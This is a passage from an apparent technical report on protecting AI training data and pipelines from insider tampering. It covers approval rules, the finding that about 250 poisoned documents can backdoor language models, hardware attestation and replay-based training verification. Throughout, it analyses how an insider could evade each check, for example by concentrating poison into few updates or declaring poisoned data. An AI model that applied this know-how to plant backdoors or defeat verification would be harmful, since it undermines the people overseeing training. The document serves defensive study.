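An administrator who can reset both approvers' passwords and log in as each of them can defeat the rule without an accomplice. The data's protection then depends entirely on that administrator's honesty, so the risk returns to at least 1 in 1,000, and it rises with every administrator who has the same power. Adding approvers doesn't reduce it. Two approving AI agents could have a similar weakness if they run on the same model, since a request that deceives one is likely to deceive the other.

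A second approver who colludes with the insider is no longer an independent check. People recruit friends, and an outside organisation that can place one insider in a company may be able to place two. NIST suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. Rotation separates an established pair, but over time it also pairs a patient insider with more colleagues, one of whom may be willing to help. Rotation works better if the insider can't predict the pairings and has to approach each new approver at some risk of being reported.

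Executives can override a two-approver rule or put pressure on the people applying it. If the chief executive orders a change, two employees may approve it even though both know it is wrong, and the record will look orderly. Some systems need a legitimate override. NIST's catalogue allows an audited override where there is a threat to life or to a critical mission, and warns that dual authorisation can be dangerous when people must respond immediately. Changes to a training dataset can usually wait a day, so a developer has little reason to allow an emergency override for its labels. If the developer does allow one, somebody whom the executive can't dismiss should read the audit record.

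Two people with different employers, administrators and sources of information are harder to corrupt together than two members of the same team. For example, the herbarium could hold one of the keys needed to sign any change to its labels. The insider would then need help from someone at the herbarium, who could compare the label with the specimen.

### How few documents an approver might need to notice

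Even an honest and diligent approver can miss the problem. The approver can check a mushroom label by looking at one photograph, but a large language model learns from far more text than anyone can read, and an attacker may need to alter very little of it.

Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

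They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers trained all four model sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing. To separate the effect of model size from that of dataset size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens. They trained every combination three times, from different random starting points.

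The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger indicated noticeably damaged text, and the successful attacks ended with increases above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. That model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data did not clearly protect it.

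Two further sets of experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned finished chatbots (gave them a smaller amount of additional training) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who often supply fine-tuning data.

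The figure of 250 comes from one attack with a simple and fairly harmless effect. A backdoor that makes a model sabotage code only in certain circumstances may need more examples. The largest model tested was small compared with current commercial systems. The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In the language experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had inserted it.

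An insider would have some advantages over an outsider who poisons web pages and hopes that a developer collects them. The insider can add poisoned documents after the filters have run, confirm that they are in the final dataset and write their provenance records. If a later training stage weakens the resulting backdoor, an insider with access to that stage can add more poisoned examples.

### Sampling a billion documents

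Suppose an approver has to sign off a dataset of one billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and reads a random sample. If N is the number of documents, m the number of poisoned ones and s the size of the sample, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned document is approximately

1 − (1 − m/N)ˢ ≈ 1 − e^(−sm/N).

For a sample of 100,000, sm/N is 0.025, and the chance is about 2.5%. For a 95% chance, the approver would have to draw about 12 million documents. Checking them at a minute each would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work. Checking the vehicle recordings was much easier because false labels made up 0.5% of them, a share 20,000 times as large.

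The required sample grows in proportion to the dataset. If attackers need the same 250 documents whatever the dataset's size, doubling it doubles the approver's work without adding to the attackers'. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) also conclude in *AI Integrity* that sampling and manual inspection become harder as datasets grow.

The approver can do much better by reviewing each change before it is added to the dataset. If all 250 poisoned documents arrive in one change, the number of documents the approver has to read depends on the size of that change.

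| Documents in the change | Sample for a 95% chance of drawing a poisoned one | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 120 | 2 hours |
| 1 million | About 12,000 | 200 hours |
| 1 billion | About 12 million | 200,000 hours |

Limiting the size of each change helps, but an insider can spread poisoned documents across many changes. If each of 250 changes contains 10,000 documents, one of them poisoned, a reader who samples 120 documents from every change reads 30,000 in all and has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned document. A reader who samples only some of the changes has a lower chance. The team could also group changes by the person who made them and sample more heavily from anyone able to alter both the data and its provenance records, as long as the insider can't submit changes under somebody else's name.

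All these figures hold only if the reader recognises every poisoned document on sight. If the reader recognises one in ten, the sample from the billion documents must grow from 12 million to about 120 million. The documents in the main experiment were fairly conspicuous, with a long run of random tokens in each, but ordinary web data also contains broken pages and meaningless text, so a reader could easily delete one such document as rubbish and approve the other 249.

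Software can check all billion documents rather than a sample. A filter for random text would probably find most of the documents in this experiment, but a different attack could use fluent text. Souly and colleagues cite a method that teaches a model a chosen response to a prompt without including that response in the training data. A filter searching for the response would find nothing, and neither would an approver who read every document looking for it.

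## Hardware attestation of the training pipeline in Atlas

Neither an approver's sign-off on a dataset nor its hash in an outside log shows that the training machines used that dataset. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) propose running the pipeline inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), so that the processor can sign evidence of which code ran. All three work at Intel Labs, and Intel makes the TEE they used.

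### From signed manifests to hardware evidence

VAMP, which Stokes and colleagues proposed at Microsoft in 2021, uses signed manifests for datasets, training software and finished models. A "transformation manifest" links an object to its sources, for example a fine-tuned model to the original model and the new training data. The model's creator checks the data and software before training, then hashes the finished model and signs a manifest for it.

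Only the creator vouches for that last manifest. If the data engineer trains the mushroom classifier on a tampered copy of the data, the engineer can still sign a manifest that names the approved dataset as the training data. The hashes of the model and the approved dataset will both be correct, so checking them won't reveal that the model was trained on different data.

In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) describe a more detailed set of signed links between data, code, settings and model weights. They warn that "trusted" in their framework does not necessarily mean secure, because the framework assumes that dataset providers and signing authorities are honest. An authorised insider may hold either role. They leave to future work how to withdraw trust from everything built on a dataset later found to be poisoned.

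For very large datasets, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing hashes of only a sample of the data blocks. If the sample covers 1% of the blocks, someone who alters one block at random has a 99% chance of escaping detection, and an insider who knows which blocks are sampled can avoid them completely. Hashing everything is probably practical. At one gigabyte a second per processor, hashing a petabyte takes one processor about 12 days, or 100 processors less than three hours.

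The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a manifest format for showing where photographs and videos came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the format to datasets and models. A model's manifest can list its training data as an "ingredient", with an address and a hash. A signature can verify even when the manifest it covers is wrong, as the guidance accidentally shows. Its sample manifest for a brain-tumour model labels the file describing the network's structure as binary data and the parameter file as XML, the reverse of what the surrounding text says.

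C2PA lets a model's provider attach an attestation of the software and devices that created the model. Atlas stores its records in C2PA's format and makes this hardware evidence central.

### Measuring the code and signing the measurement

An administrator should be unable to edit labels inside a TEE because, as *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains, it protects data even from an attacker who controls the machine's operating system. Remote attestation lets somebody elsewhere check what is running there. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, describe how it would work for training:

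1. The processor hashes the training code as it loads the code into the TEE. This hash is called a measurement.
2. The processor signs the measurement with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
3. The training code hashes the data it uses and the weights it produces, and adds both hashes to a signed report.
4. A verifier checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturer, then compares each hash with an expected value.

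A backdoored program running in a genuine TEE gets a genuine signature, so the verifier can detect it only by comparing its hash with that of the approved program.

A measurement taken at launch also doesn't cover what happens later. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) warns that an attacker may replace a model's weights after the hardware has measured them, or divert the program so that its outputs come from somewhere else. It describes systems that go further by proving that the attested operation ran and that only its latest run influenced the output.

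Training data have the same weakness. If software hashes a file on disk and the training program reads the file later, an insider can replace it in between. Hashing the data as they enter protected memory is safer. VAMP can check small batches during training, but it needs a separate set of hashes for every batch size the developer might use.

### What Atlas records at each stage

Atlas is designed for pipelines that several organisations share. One may own the data, another may rent out the machines and a third may store the finished models. Spoczynski and colleagues treat all three as possible attackers, including malicious insiders at the company that runs the machines.

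An attestation client runs alongside each stage of the pipeline. It hashes every input and output, collects information about the software and hardware, and signs the resulting record with a key generated by the TEE. During data processing, it also tracks changes to the dataset and the operations that made them. During training, it tracks changes to the weights and settings. Spoczynski and colleagues say less about evaluation and deployment, but the same general method applies.

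A transparency service stores the records in an append-only log, along with the expected hashes, which Atlas calls "golden values". A verification service checks each file's signature and hash, then the hardware's evidence about the stage that produced it. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so the verification service can trace a model back through training and filtering, as far as the verifier's policy requires.

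### A mushroom dataset in an attested pipeline

Let D₀ be the raw mushroom dataset. A filter removes blurred photographs to produce D₁, and a training program uses D₁ to produce the weights W. Leaving out the details of the machine, the two records are

A₁ = (H(filter), H(D₀), H(D₁), settings)

A₂ = (H(trainer), H(D₁), H(A₁), settings, H(W)),

where H is a hash function. Because A₂ contains the hash of A₁, nobody can later substitute a different filtering record without breaking the link. The table assumes that the hardware works, that the client hashes the same data the programs read, and that the engineer can't alter the expected values.

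| What the engineer does | Whether it shows |
|---|---|
| Relabels the death cap between filtering and training | Yes, because the data entering training don't match the filter's output |
| Alters the filter to delete correctly labelled death caps | Yes, because the filter's measurement changes |
| Skips the filter | Yes, because the chain has no filtering record |
| Trains on another dataset and claims to have used D₁ | Yes, because the record contains the hash of the data that training used |
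| Replaces the weights after training | Yes, if the recipient hashes them |
| Changes how blurred a photograph must be for the filter to remove it | Only if the verifier has an expected value for that setting |
| Relabels the death cap before anyone records the hash of D₀ | No |

The false claim about D₁ is the one VAMP could not detect. If the measurement had covered the shuffling code at ByteDance, attestation might also have exposed the alterations that former colleagues alleged.

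The records also reduce how much reviewers have to read. Two engineers can review a filter of a few hundred lines. If they approve it and record its hash, attestation can show that this filter produced D₁ from D₀, so the reviewers don't have to compare the two datasets by hand. They need a reproducible build, because the hardware measures the compiled program, and its hash alone doesn't show that it came from the source code they read.

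### What the prototype tested

Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype using Intel TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. They used it to fine-tune BERT, a language model, and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test, mostly from generating manifests. Storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half.

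Atlas describes these measurements as preliminary and says more extensive ones are planned. The 8% may also be low for a stricter system, since the paper says that continuously attesting every component adds significant overhead. Its security evaluation argues from the design and does not test the prototype against attackers, so nobody yet knows how reliably the prototype would catch the changes in the table. The prototype also runs the verification service inside the attestation client for convenience, which in a real deployment would place the checker at the company it is supposed to check.

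The main alternative that needs no trusted hardware is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. According to *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, such proofs can take 518 to 4,200 times as long as training itself, even for logistic regression, a very simple model. At those rates, proving an hour of training would take between three weeks and six months, whereas Atlas's reported overhead would lengthen the same training run to about 65 minutes.

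Large models are harder to protect this way because they train on graphics processors (GPUs), often across many machines. Atlas protects data moving between the main processor and the GPU, but Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge gaps in GPU attestation and leave training across several trusted execution environments (TEEs) for future work. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes the overhead of trusted computing as substantial for data-intensive training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* avoids some of this overhead by keeping only a small trusted core in the TEE. An ordinary GPU does the heavy calculations, and the core checks a random selection of them by recomputing them.

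Zingg and colleagues say that researchers have shown attested training to be viable only for small models and for fine-tuning. They expect this may soon change, because some GPUs, including Nvidia's Hopper series, now have their own TEE features.

### False data and approved code

If the engineer relabels the death cap before anyone measures D₀, every later stage will correctly record that it processed the false label. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". A developer could move the first measurement earlier by also running the labelling tool in a TEE. The hardware could then show that the approved tool ran and that the engineer entered "edible", but not which species was in the photograph.

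An insider can also tamper with the expected values. Atlas assumes that the transparency service keeps these values accurate and that verifiers apply them properly, but somebody has to approve a new hash each time the filter changes. If that person is the data engineer, they can add a line that deletes correctly labelled death caps, record the new filter's hash as its expected value, and run the filter with a valid attestation. The append-only log would keep the old value, so an auditor could see that the filter had changed.

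A developer can require two people to approve new expected values, but the approvers have to understand the code. The backdoor files stored openly in the XZ Utils repository show how hard that can be.

Attestation also depends on the hardware maker. Someone who stole the maker's signing keys could produce false reports, and a design flaw can also make false reports possible. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers presenting at a 2026 security conference had forged attestation reports on AMD processors without physical access.

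### Physical access to the machine

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the latest TEE protections from Intel and AMD and, according to SecurityWeek, Nvidia's GPU attestation. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still considers such attacks out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

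AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* does list fixes, from December 2025, for a separate flaw that also requires physical access. AMD describes them as an additional layer of defence but still considers the attack outside what SEV is meant to stop. Spoczynski and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from Atlas's protections.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat that secure enclaves, another name for some TEEs, are supposed to guard against. How much this matters for insider tampering depends on whether the insider's job gives them physical access to the machines. A technician who replaces faulty memory enters the data centre every day, but a data engineer who works remotely may never do so. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping anyone who can change the data out of the machine room. It can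 also rent machines from another company, in which case an attack of this kind would probably need an insider at both companies.

### When moving trust to the hardware maker helps

Anyone can check a reproducible program by rebuilding it, but this doesn't work for a large language model, because retraining one is extremely expensive and the same data and code usually give slightly different weights each time. Zingg and colleagues therefore argue that users of a large language model must trust someone's account of how it was trained. In their view, attested training moves that trust from the developer to the attesting party, usually the processor's manufacturer. Users must also trust that the trusted execution environment (TEE) resists attack.

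Hardware attestation looks like a clear gain when a developer is worried about its own staff. The data engineer doesn't work for the chipmaker and has no influence over its keys. To hide a switch of datasets, the engineer would need access to the pipeline and either an accomplice at the chipmaker or a flaw in the hardware. Zingg and colleagues say that attested training gives the public full guarantees only for models with published data, code and weights, because a verifier needs all three, but a developer checking its employees already has them.

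The gain is smaller for a customer who distrusts the developer as a whole. A developer that trains in its own data centre has physical access to the hardware, and Intel and AMD exclude attacks that use such access from their protections. A developer that designs its own chips might also control the attestation keys, and would then be vouching for itself. Because attestation moves trust to a few manufacturers, one flaw could also cast doubt on many developers' reports at once.

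Even a sound report shows only that the stated code ran on the stated data. The user still has to trust the developer's choice of both. For the data, Zingg and colleagues suggest that a developer publish the dataset's hash on a timestamped ledger, then use a public source of random numbers to choose which records to train on and in what order. If the draw kept half the records, an insider who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training run would have to plant about 500, which might make them easier to find. The idea is untested and would need attestation or something similar to show that training used the records drawn.

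### Signing data at the sensor

Attested capture brings the first record closer to the event. A camera or microphone with a protected key signs each recording as it is made, before anyone on the data team can access the file. Stokes and colleagues mention the Content Authenticity Initiative, which uses secure hardware in cameras to sign photographs this way. C2PA also describes data with signatures traceable to the sensing device.

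With signed capture, the insider couldn't replace a traffic recording or pass off the Northern Fungus Archive's photographs as the herbarium's. But the archive could buy its own signing camera and truthfully sign its photographs under its own name. The team would still have to decide whether to accept that camera's key.

Signing the sound would not have exposed the 48 relabelled trucks, but signed roadside video of the same vehicles might have, because the insider would have had no opportunity to edit it. The herbarium could photograph each specimen with its catalogue tag in the frame, so that the signed image includes the identification.

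A genuine camera will also sign a photograph of a printed picture. C2PA's guidance says that a signature traceable to a sensor provides assurance that an input is not part of an attempt to extract the model. That claim seems too strong, because an attacker can point a real camera at images prepared for that purpose. Whoever maintains a roadside sensor also has physical access to it. Software that crops or edits the recordings would need to produce its own attested records. Much of a language model's training data, such as web pages and raters' opinions, never passes through a sensor.

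## Checking a training run by replay with Training Witnesses

Atlas uses a processor's signature to show which data a training program used. Other methods check whether a finished model came from the declared data and nothing else, either by rerunning parts of the training run or by proving that its arithmetic was correct. For example, the data engineer could declare the approved mushroom dataset, then train the model on a few hundred extra photographs of death caps labelled edible. Neither the manifest nor the outside log would reveal the extra photographs.

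The simplest check would be to train the model again and compare the results. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) reject this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* because a government that checked every model this way would need as much computing power as all the AI developers combined. The retrained model also wouldn't match the original exactly.

### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues use the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier of which data produced a model. In their version, the trainer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier then checks these for signs that the trainer's account is false.

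One test relies on memorisation. A language model temporarily fits the examples it has just trained on better than text it has never seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues measure this as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d,

where the loss is the model's prediction error. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. If the trainer skipped d or invented the checkpoint, there is usually no jump. The verifier can test a random 1% of the examples, and the new tests together cost about 1.3% as much as the original training.

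A dishonest trainer might also design data that steer the model towards weights chosen in advance. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive both the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single bit of the data changes the order completely, so the trainer can't tailor an example to the weights the model will have when it reaches that example.

The memorisation test can find data the trainer left out, but not data the trainer secretly added, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. Rerunning the training between two checkpoints reveals additions, but a verifier can practically rerun only a few stretches of the run. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model, large additions to one stretch made the weights move unusually far, so the verifier could see which stretch to rerun. The verifier would miss a modest addition in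 a few places. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof that a developer correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, which a verifier can check without seeing the model or the dataset.

The proofs are slow to produce because the software must account for every intermediate value in the computation, using exact arithmetic that AI processors are not designed for. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that Kaizen, a system built by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, needed 882 seconds for each update of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that a newer system takes two to four minutes to prove one fine-tuning step for models of 3 to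 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another on a single GPU would take two to four weeks. The newer system covers only low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed.

*zkLLMPoT* proves that the trained model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs an auditor chose, rather than proving every training step. Xia and colleagues say this proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. But a model with a backdoor can also perform well on ordinary inputs, so the proof doesn't show whether the trainer added data.

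In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that developers could verify even the largest training runs. They estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. An earlier estimate put the overhead of such proofs at about 500,000 times the cost of training.

This approach reduces the work mainly by having the developer prove only random samples of the arithmetic. The developer commits to the data, the weights and many intermediate results, while devices on the network independently record what the machines send one another. An auditor then chooses which values the developer must prove. Checking 4,605 random entries in a result would almost certainly reveal a deviation that affected at least 1% of that result's entries.

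The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its title. The overall costs are estimates, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust each weight, for a full language model in the number format GPUs use. They rank producing one as the riskiest of 13 open problems and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

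### Recording each update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a cheaper method, intended to let researchers prove that they trained their models only on the stated data and not, for example, on test questions. A developer could use the same method to check its own staff.

Training consists of a long series of updates. For update i, the program takes the current parameters θᵢ, the optimiser's state sᵢ and a batch of data dᵢ. The optimiser is the part of the program that decides how far to move each parameter, and its state usually includes running averages from earlier updates. The program computes

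(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ),

where f is the declared training procedure. If the recorded result differs from what f gives for the recorded data, the update is false.

The method involves a trainer, a prover and a verifier. The trainer runs the job and may be dishonest. The prover is software that runs beside the job on the same machine and writes the record. The verifier checks the record later and has the model's starting parameters and optimiser state. The trainer may control most of the prover, but not a small attestation program inside it that holds the signing keys. In the mushroom example, the data engineer would be the trainer and an independent auditor would be the verifier.

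Each update goes through the following steps:

1. The prover records fingerprints of the parameters, the optimiser's state and the batch.
2. The training program performs the update, and the prover records fingerprints of the new parameters and state.
3. The attestation program hashes these entries with the previous record and a number used only for this run. The result determines whether it will replay the update.
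4. If it replays the update, the prover restores the earlier state, runs the declared procedure on the recorded batch and compares the results.
5. The attestation program signs the record and adds it to the chain.

The trainer has to commit to the result in step 2 before knowing whether it will be replayed, and so can't cheat only on the updates that nobody will check. Replaying on the same machine also avoids the differences between machines that make ordinary reruns hard to compare.

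Each record contains a hash of the one before it, as in Haber and Stornetta's timestamping scheme. The signing key changes after every record, so someone who steals the current key can't use it to sign a new version of an earlier record.

The prover fingerprints each batch in two ways. A cryptographic hash covers the whole batch. The prover also computes a simpler hash for every run of L consecutive tokens, which lets a verifier search for a passage without seeing the rest of the data. If the tokens are represented by the numbers x₁ to x_L, this hash is

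x₁aᴸ⁻¹ + x₂aᴸ⁻² + … + x_L (mod p),

where a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. To move along by one token, the software removes the first term, multiplies by a and adds the new token. This is much quicker than starting again.

A verifier with the approved data can compute the same hashes and look for any in the record that don't match that data. If the engineer adds extra documents to the recorded batches, they show up as undeclared data. To hide them, the engineer has to record one batch and train on another, but then the update doesn't match the recorded batch.

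### A sketch of the parameters

Saving the full model after every update would take too much space. At four bytes per parameter, a model with 2 billion parameters occupies 8 gigabytes, so 10,000 copies would take up 80 terabytes. Liu and Sharma instead save a hash of a "sketch", a smaller set of numbers calculated from the weights.

To make the sketch, the prover multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix Q with no more columns than rows, and usually far fewer. For example, if a row of weights is (3, 1, 4, 2) and Q is a single column whose entries are all ½, the sketch of that row is (3 + 1 + 4 + 2)/2 = 5. If somebody raises one weight by 1, the sketch becomes 5.5, but if they also lower another weight by 1, it returns to 5 and both changes are hidden.

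Adding columns to Q makes this kind of cancellation harder. Liu and Sharma prove that if Q has l columns, a hidden change must alter at least l + 1 weights in any row it touches. Unlike an ordinary hash of the weights, the sketch can also tolerate small rounding differences when a verifier recomputes it on other hardware.

A replay compares the sketch, the optimiser's entire state and one randomly chosen parameter. Comparing this parameter gives the prover some chance of catching a change that the sketch misses.

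### What the theorems guarantee

Let I be the number of false updates in the record. The completeness theorem states that

Pr[verifier accepts | I = 0 and the final model is in the record] = 1.

An honest trainer therefore always passes. The fingerprints depend only on their inputs and the protocol's settings, so an honest replay reproduces them exactly.

The soundness theorem limits a dishonest trainer's chance of passing:

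Pr[verifier accepts | I ≥ k] ≤ εᵏ,

where ε is an upper limit on the chance that one false update escapes detection. A second part of the theorem covers a trainer who keeps an honest record but presents a different model. That trainer has a negligible chance of success, because the record contains a hash of each checkpoint the trainer releases.

As a simplification, suppose the prover replays each update with probability 1%, independently of the others, and a replay always exposes a false update. The chance of catching at least one of k false updates is then 1 − 0.99ᵏ.

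| False updates | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 299 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |

The chance of detection depends on the number of false updates, not the length of the run. If the engineer hides 250 poisoned documents, the chance is about 92% when each goes into a separate update, but 1% if they all fit into one. Souly and colleagues scattered their poisoned documents at random, so their main experiment doesn't show whether poisoning a single batch would create a backdoor.

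Liu and Sharma's proven bound is much weaker than this calculation because it also covers changes designed to be invisible in the sketch. Only the comparison of one random parameter can catch those changes. In a model with 100 million parameters whose narrowest sketch has 99 columns, a hidden change might alter as few as 100 parameters, so a replay would have a one in a million chance of picking an altered one. Since the prover replays only 1% of updates, the chance of catching each false update is one in 100 million. Under this bound, a 50% chance of detection would take about 69 million false updates. The GPT-2 model that Choi and colleagues trained had only 18,000 updates.

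For most insiders, the simplified calculation is probably closer to the truth. Training on extra documents changes a large share of the parameters, and these changes would hardly ever cancel out in the sketch by accident. The extra training would normally also change the optimiser's state, which the replay compares in full. An insider could reach the worst case only by leaving the optimiser's state alone, making a few changes that cancel out in the sketch, and still planting a useful backdoor. But the theorem doesn't rule this out, so the 95% figure for 299 false updates is not a guarantee.

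Both calculations assume that the trainer has only one attempt. Liu and Sharma's protocol registers each run under a single-use number and rejects abandoned runs. They add that retrying would be impractical anyway, because a cheating trainer would need an average of 100 full training runs. This figure seems too high. With 69 false updates, half of all runs would pass, so the trainer would need only two attempts on average. With 299, it would need about 20. The rule against retries is therefore essential, and somebody other than the trainer has to enforce it.

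### Tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. In the data experiments, they replaced, added or removed training sequences and replayed 1% of updates. When sequences were changed as often as published poisoning attacks require, the system detected the changes almost every time. The detection rates closely matched their theory.

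Training Witnesses tests its method on tampering spread evenly over the training run, which suits a method that replays random updates. By the simplified calculation, an insider who concentrated the same documents in ten updates would have about a 90% chance of escaping detection.

Of the earlier methods compared with Training Witnesses, Choi and colleagues' memorisation test was reasonably fast but, as they had acknowledged, did not reliably detect added data. Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia's method can replay updates, as Training Witnesses does, but it has to copy the full training state out of the GPU and was much slower.

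For a model with 2.02 billion parameters split across two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Part of the extra work fits into time that the GPUs would otherwise spend communicating with each other. The verifier needs little computing power because it checks the record as a stream instead of rerunning the training.

Liu and Sharma also tried to defeat the sketch, whose matrix is visible in the record. They adjusted the weights of an honestly trained model to change its answers to chosen inputs, while keeping its other behaviour and its sketch as close to the original as possible. The sketch detected every altered model they report. They used one model with 100 million parameters and a very strict tolerance for rounding differences, about one part in 100,000. A verifier who had to allow larger differences between machines might miss some of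 these changes.

### Trusting a program on the trainer's machine

All these results assume that the trainer can't forge the attestation program's output. The program runs on a computer that the trainer controls, and anyone who extracted its signing keys could write a complete record of a training run that never happened, including successful replays. Atlas relies on the processor to protect such keys, whereas Training Witnesses hides them in deliberately obscure code, a technique called white-box cryptography.

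Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. Their proofs allow for a stronger version in which a zero-knowledge system would verify the attestation program, but they measured speed on the version with hidden keys. That version also runs in the same Python process as the trainer's own code. They added checks to stop the trainer from altering the functions this version relies on, but describe the protection as "best-effort".

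Liu and Sharma have done little to test this assumption. They gave the software to an AI coding agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent failed after eight hours. They say this was not a full security audit, and an insider at a developer might have months to try.

Running the attestation program in a trusted execution environment would probably make its keys harder to steal, but the verifier would then have to trust the hardware maker. *ReplayAudit* (2026) lists a system, AFTUNE, that uses such an environment for sampled checks of fine-tuning. The replay could also run on someone else's hardware. In *OVIG* (2026), the trainer commits to its evidence, then a committee reruns randomly chosen stretches of the training and votes on whether to accept them. An insider who controls the training machine can't fake the committee's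 results, but the committee has to see some of the data and allow for differences between its hardware and the trainer's.

The starting model is another possible weakness. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't hide much undeclared information in it, because the verifier has a copy to inspect. But a backdoor may not be visible in the weights. If the engineer fine-tunes a model that already contains one, every recorded update can be genuine even if the resulting model has the backdoor too. The verifier would therefore also need a trustworthy record of how the starting model was trained.

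An insider could also hide data inside the training program. To limit this, the system seals the compiled procedure and measures its size, since a program that contained a whole dataset would be conspicuously large. A small amount of poisoned data would be harder to notice, as 250 documents of 4 kilobytes each, for example, would add only 1 megabyte. The verifier can check the record without seeing the procedure, so somebody else has to review the code.

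### Poisoned data that were declared

Suppose the engineer relabels the death cap before the team approves the mushroom dataset. The engineer then trains on exactly that dataset, using the approved program and an honest starting model. Every update is the correct result of f on the declared batch, so I = 0. By the completeness theorem, the verifier accepts the run with probability 1.

Replaying every update instead of 1% wouldn't change this, because each replay would use the same false label and get the same result. A stronger attestation program or a wider sketch wouldn't change it either. A zero-knowledge proof of training has the same limit, since it shows that the model came from the committed dataset, whatever that dataset contains.

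Replay therefore has about a 92% chance of detecting the 250 poisoned documents if the insider hides them in 250 separate updates, but no chance if the insider declares them. An insider who can write to the approved dataset has good reason to declare them there, although reviewers could then find them before training.

If someone later discovers one of the documents, an investigator can also hash a passage from it and search the record to find out whether the model trained on that passage, and in which update. The search finds only exact matches, so it would miss a reworded copy.

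## Proposals for frontier AI developers to record all training data

A replay certificate can show that a model trained only on the data its developer declared, but only if someone recorded that data first. Two proposals from 2026 call for frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) to keep a tamper-proof record of everything a model trains on.

The more detailed proposal comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In its report on AI integrity, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers:

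- keep datasets in write-once storage, where nobody can alter a file after saving it, and hold copies in several locations
- require several people to authorise any change to a dataset
- log every filter and other transformation they apply to the data
- record where and when they collected each web page, and which model wrote each piece of synthetic (machine-generated) data
- recompute the hashes of stored files from time to time.

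Write-once storage would stop the data engineer from overwriting the death cap's label. The engineer would have to save the new label beside the original, as a correction, and get it approved. Like an outside log, though, write-once storage can't correct a label that was already false when it was saved.

Developers need to know which model wrote their synthetic data because of subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits even when the output is unrelated to them. Reading the output may therefore not reveal the problem. The effect occurs only if both models derive from the same base model, so a developer that knows the source of each sample can be more suspicious of output from the same family as the model being trained. The system that ran the source model has to record the source, because an insider who enters it by hand can name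 a different model.

### Executives and AI agents as insiders

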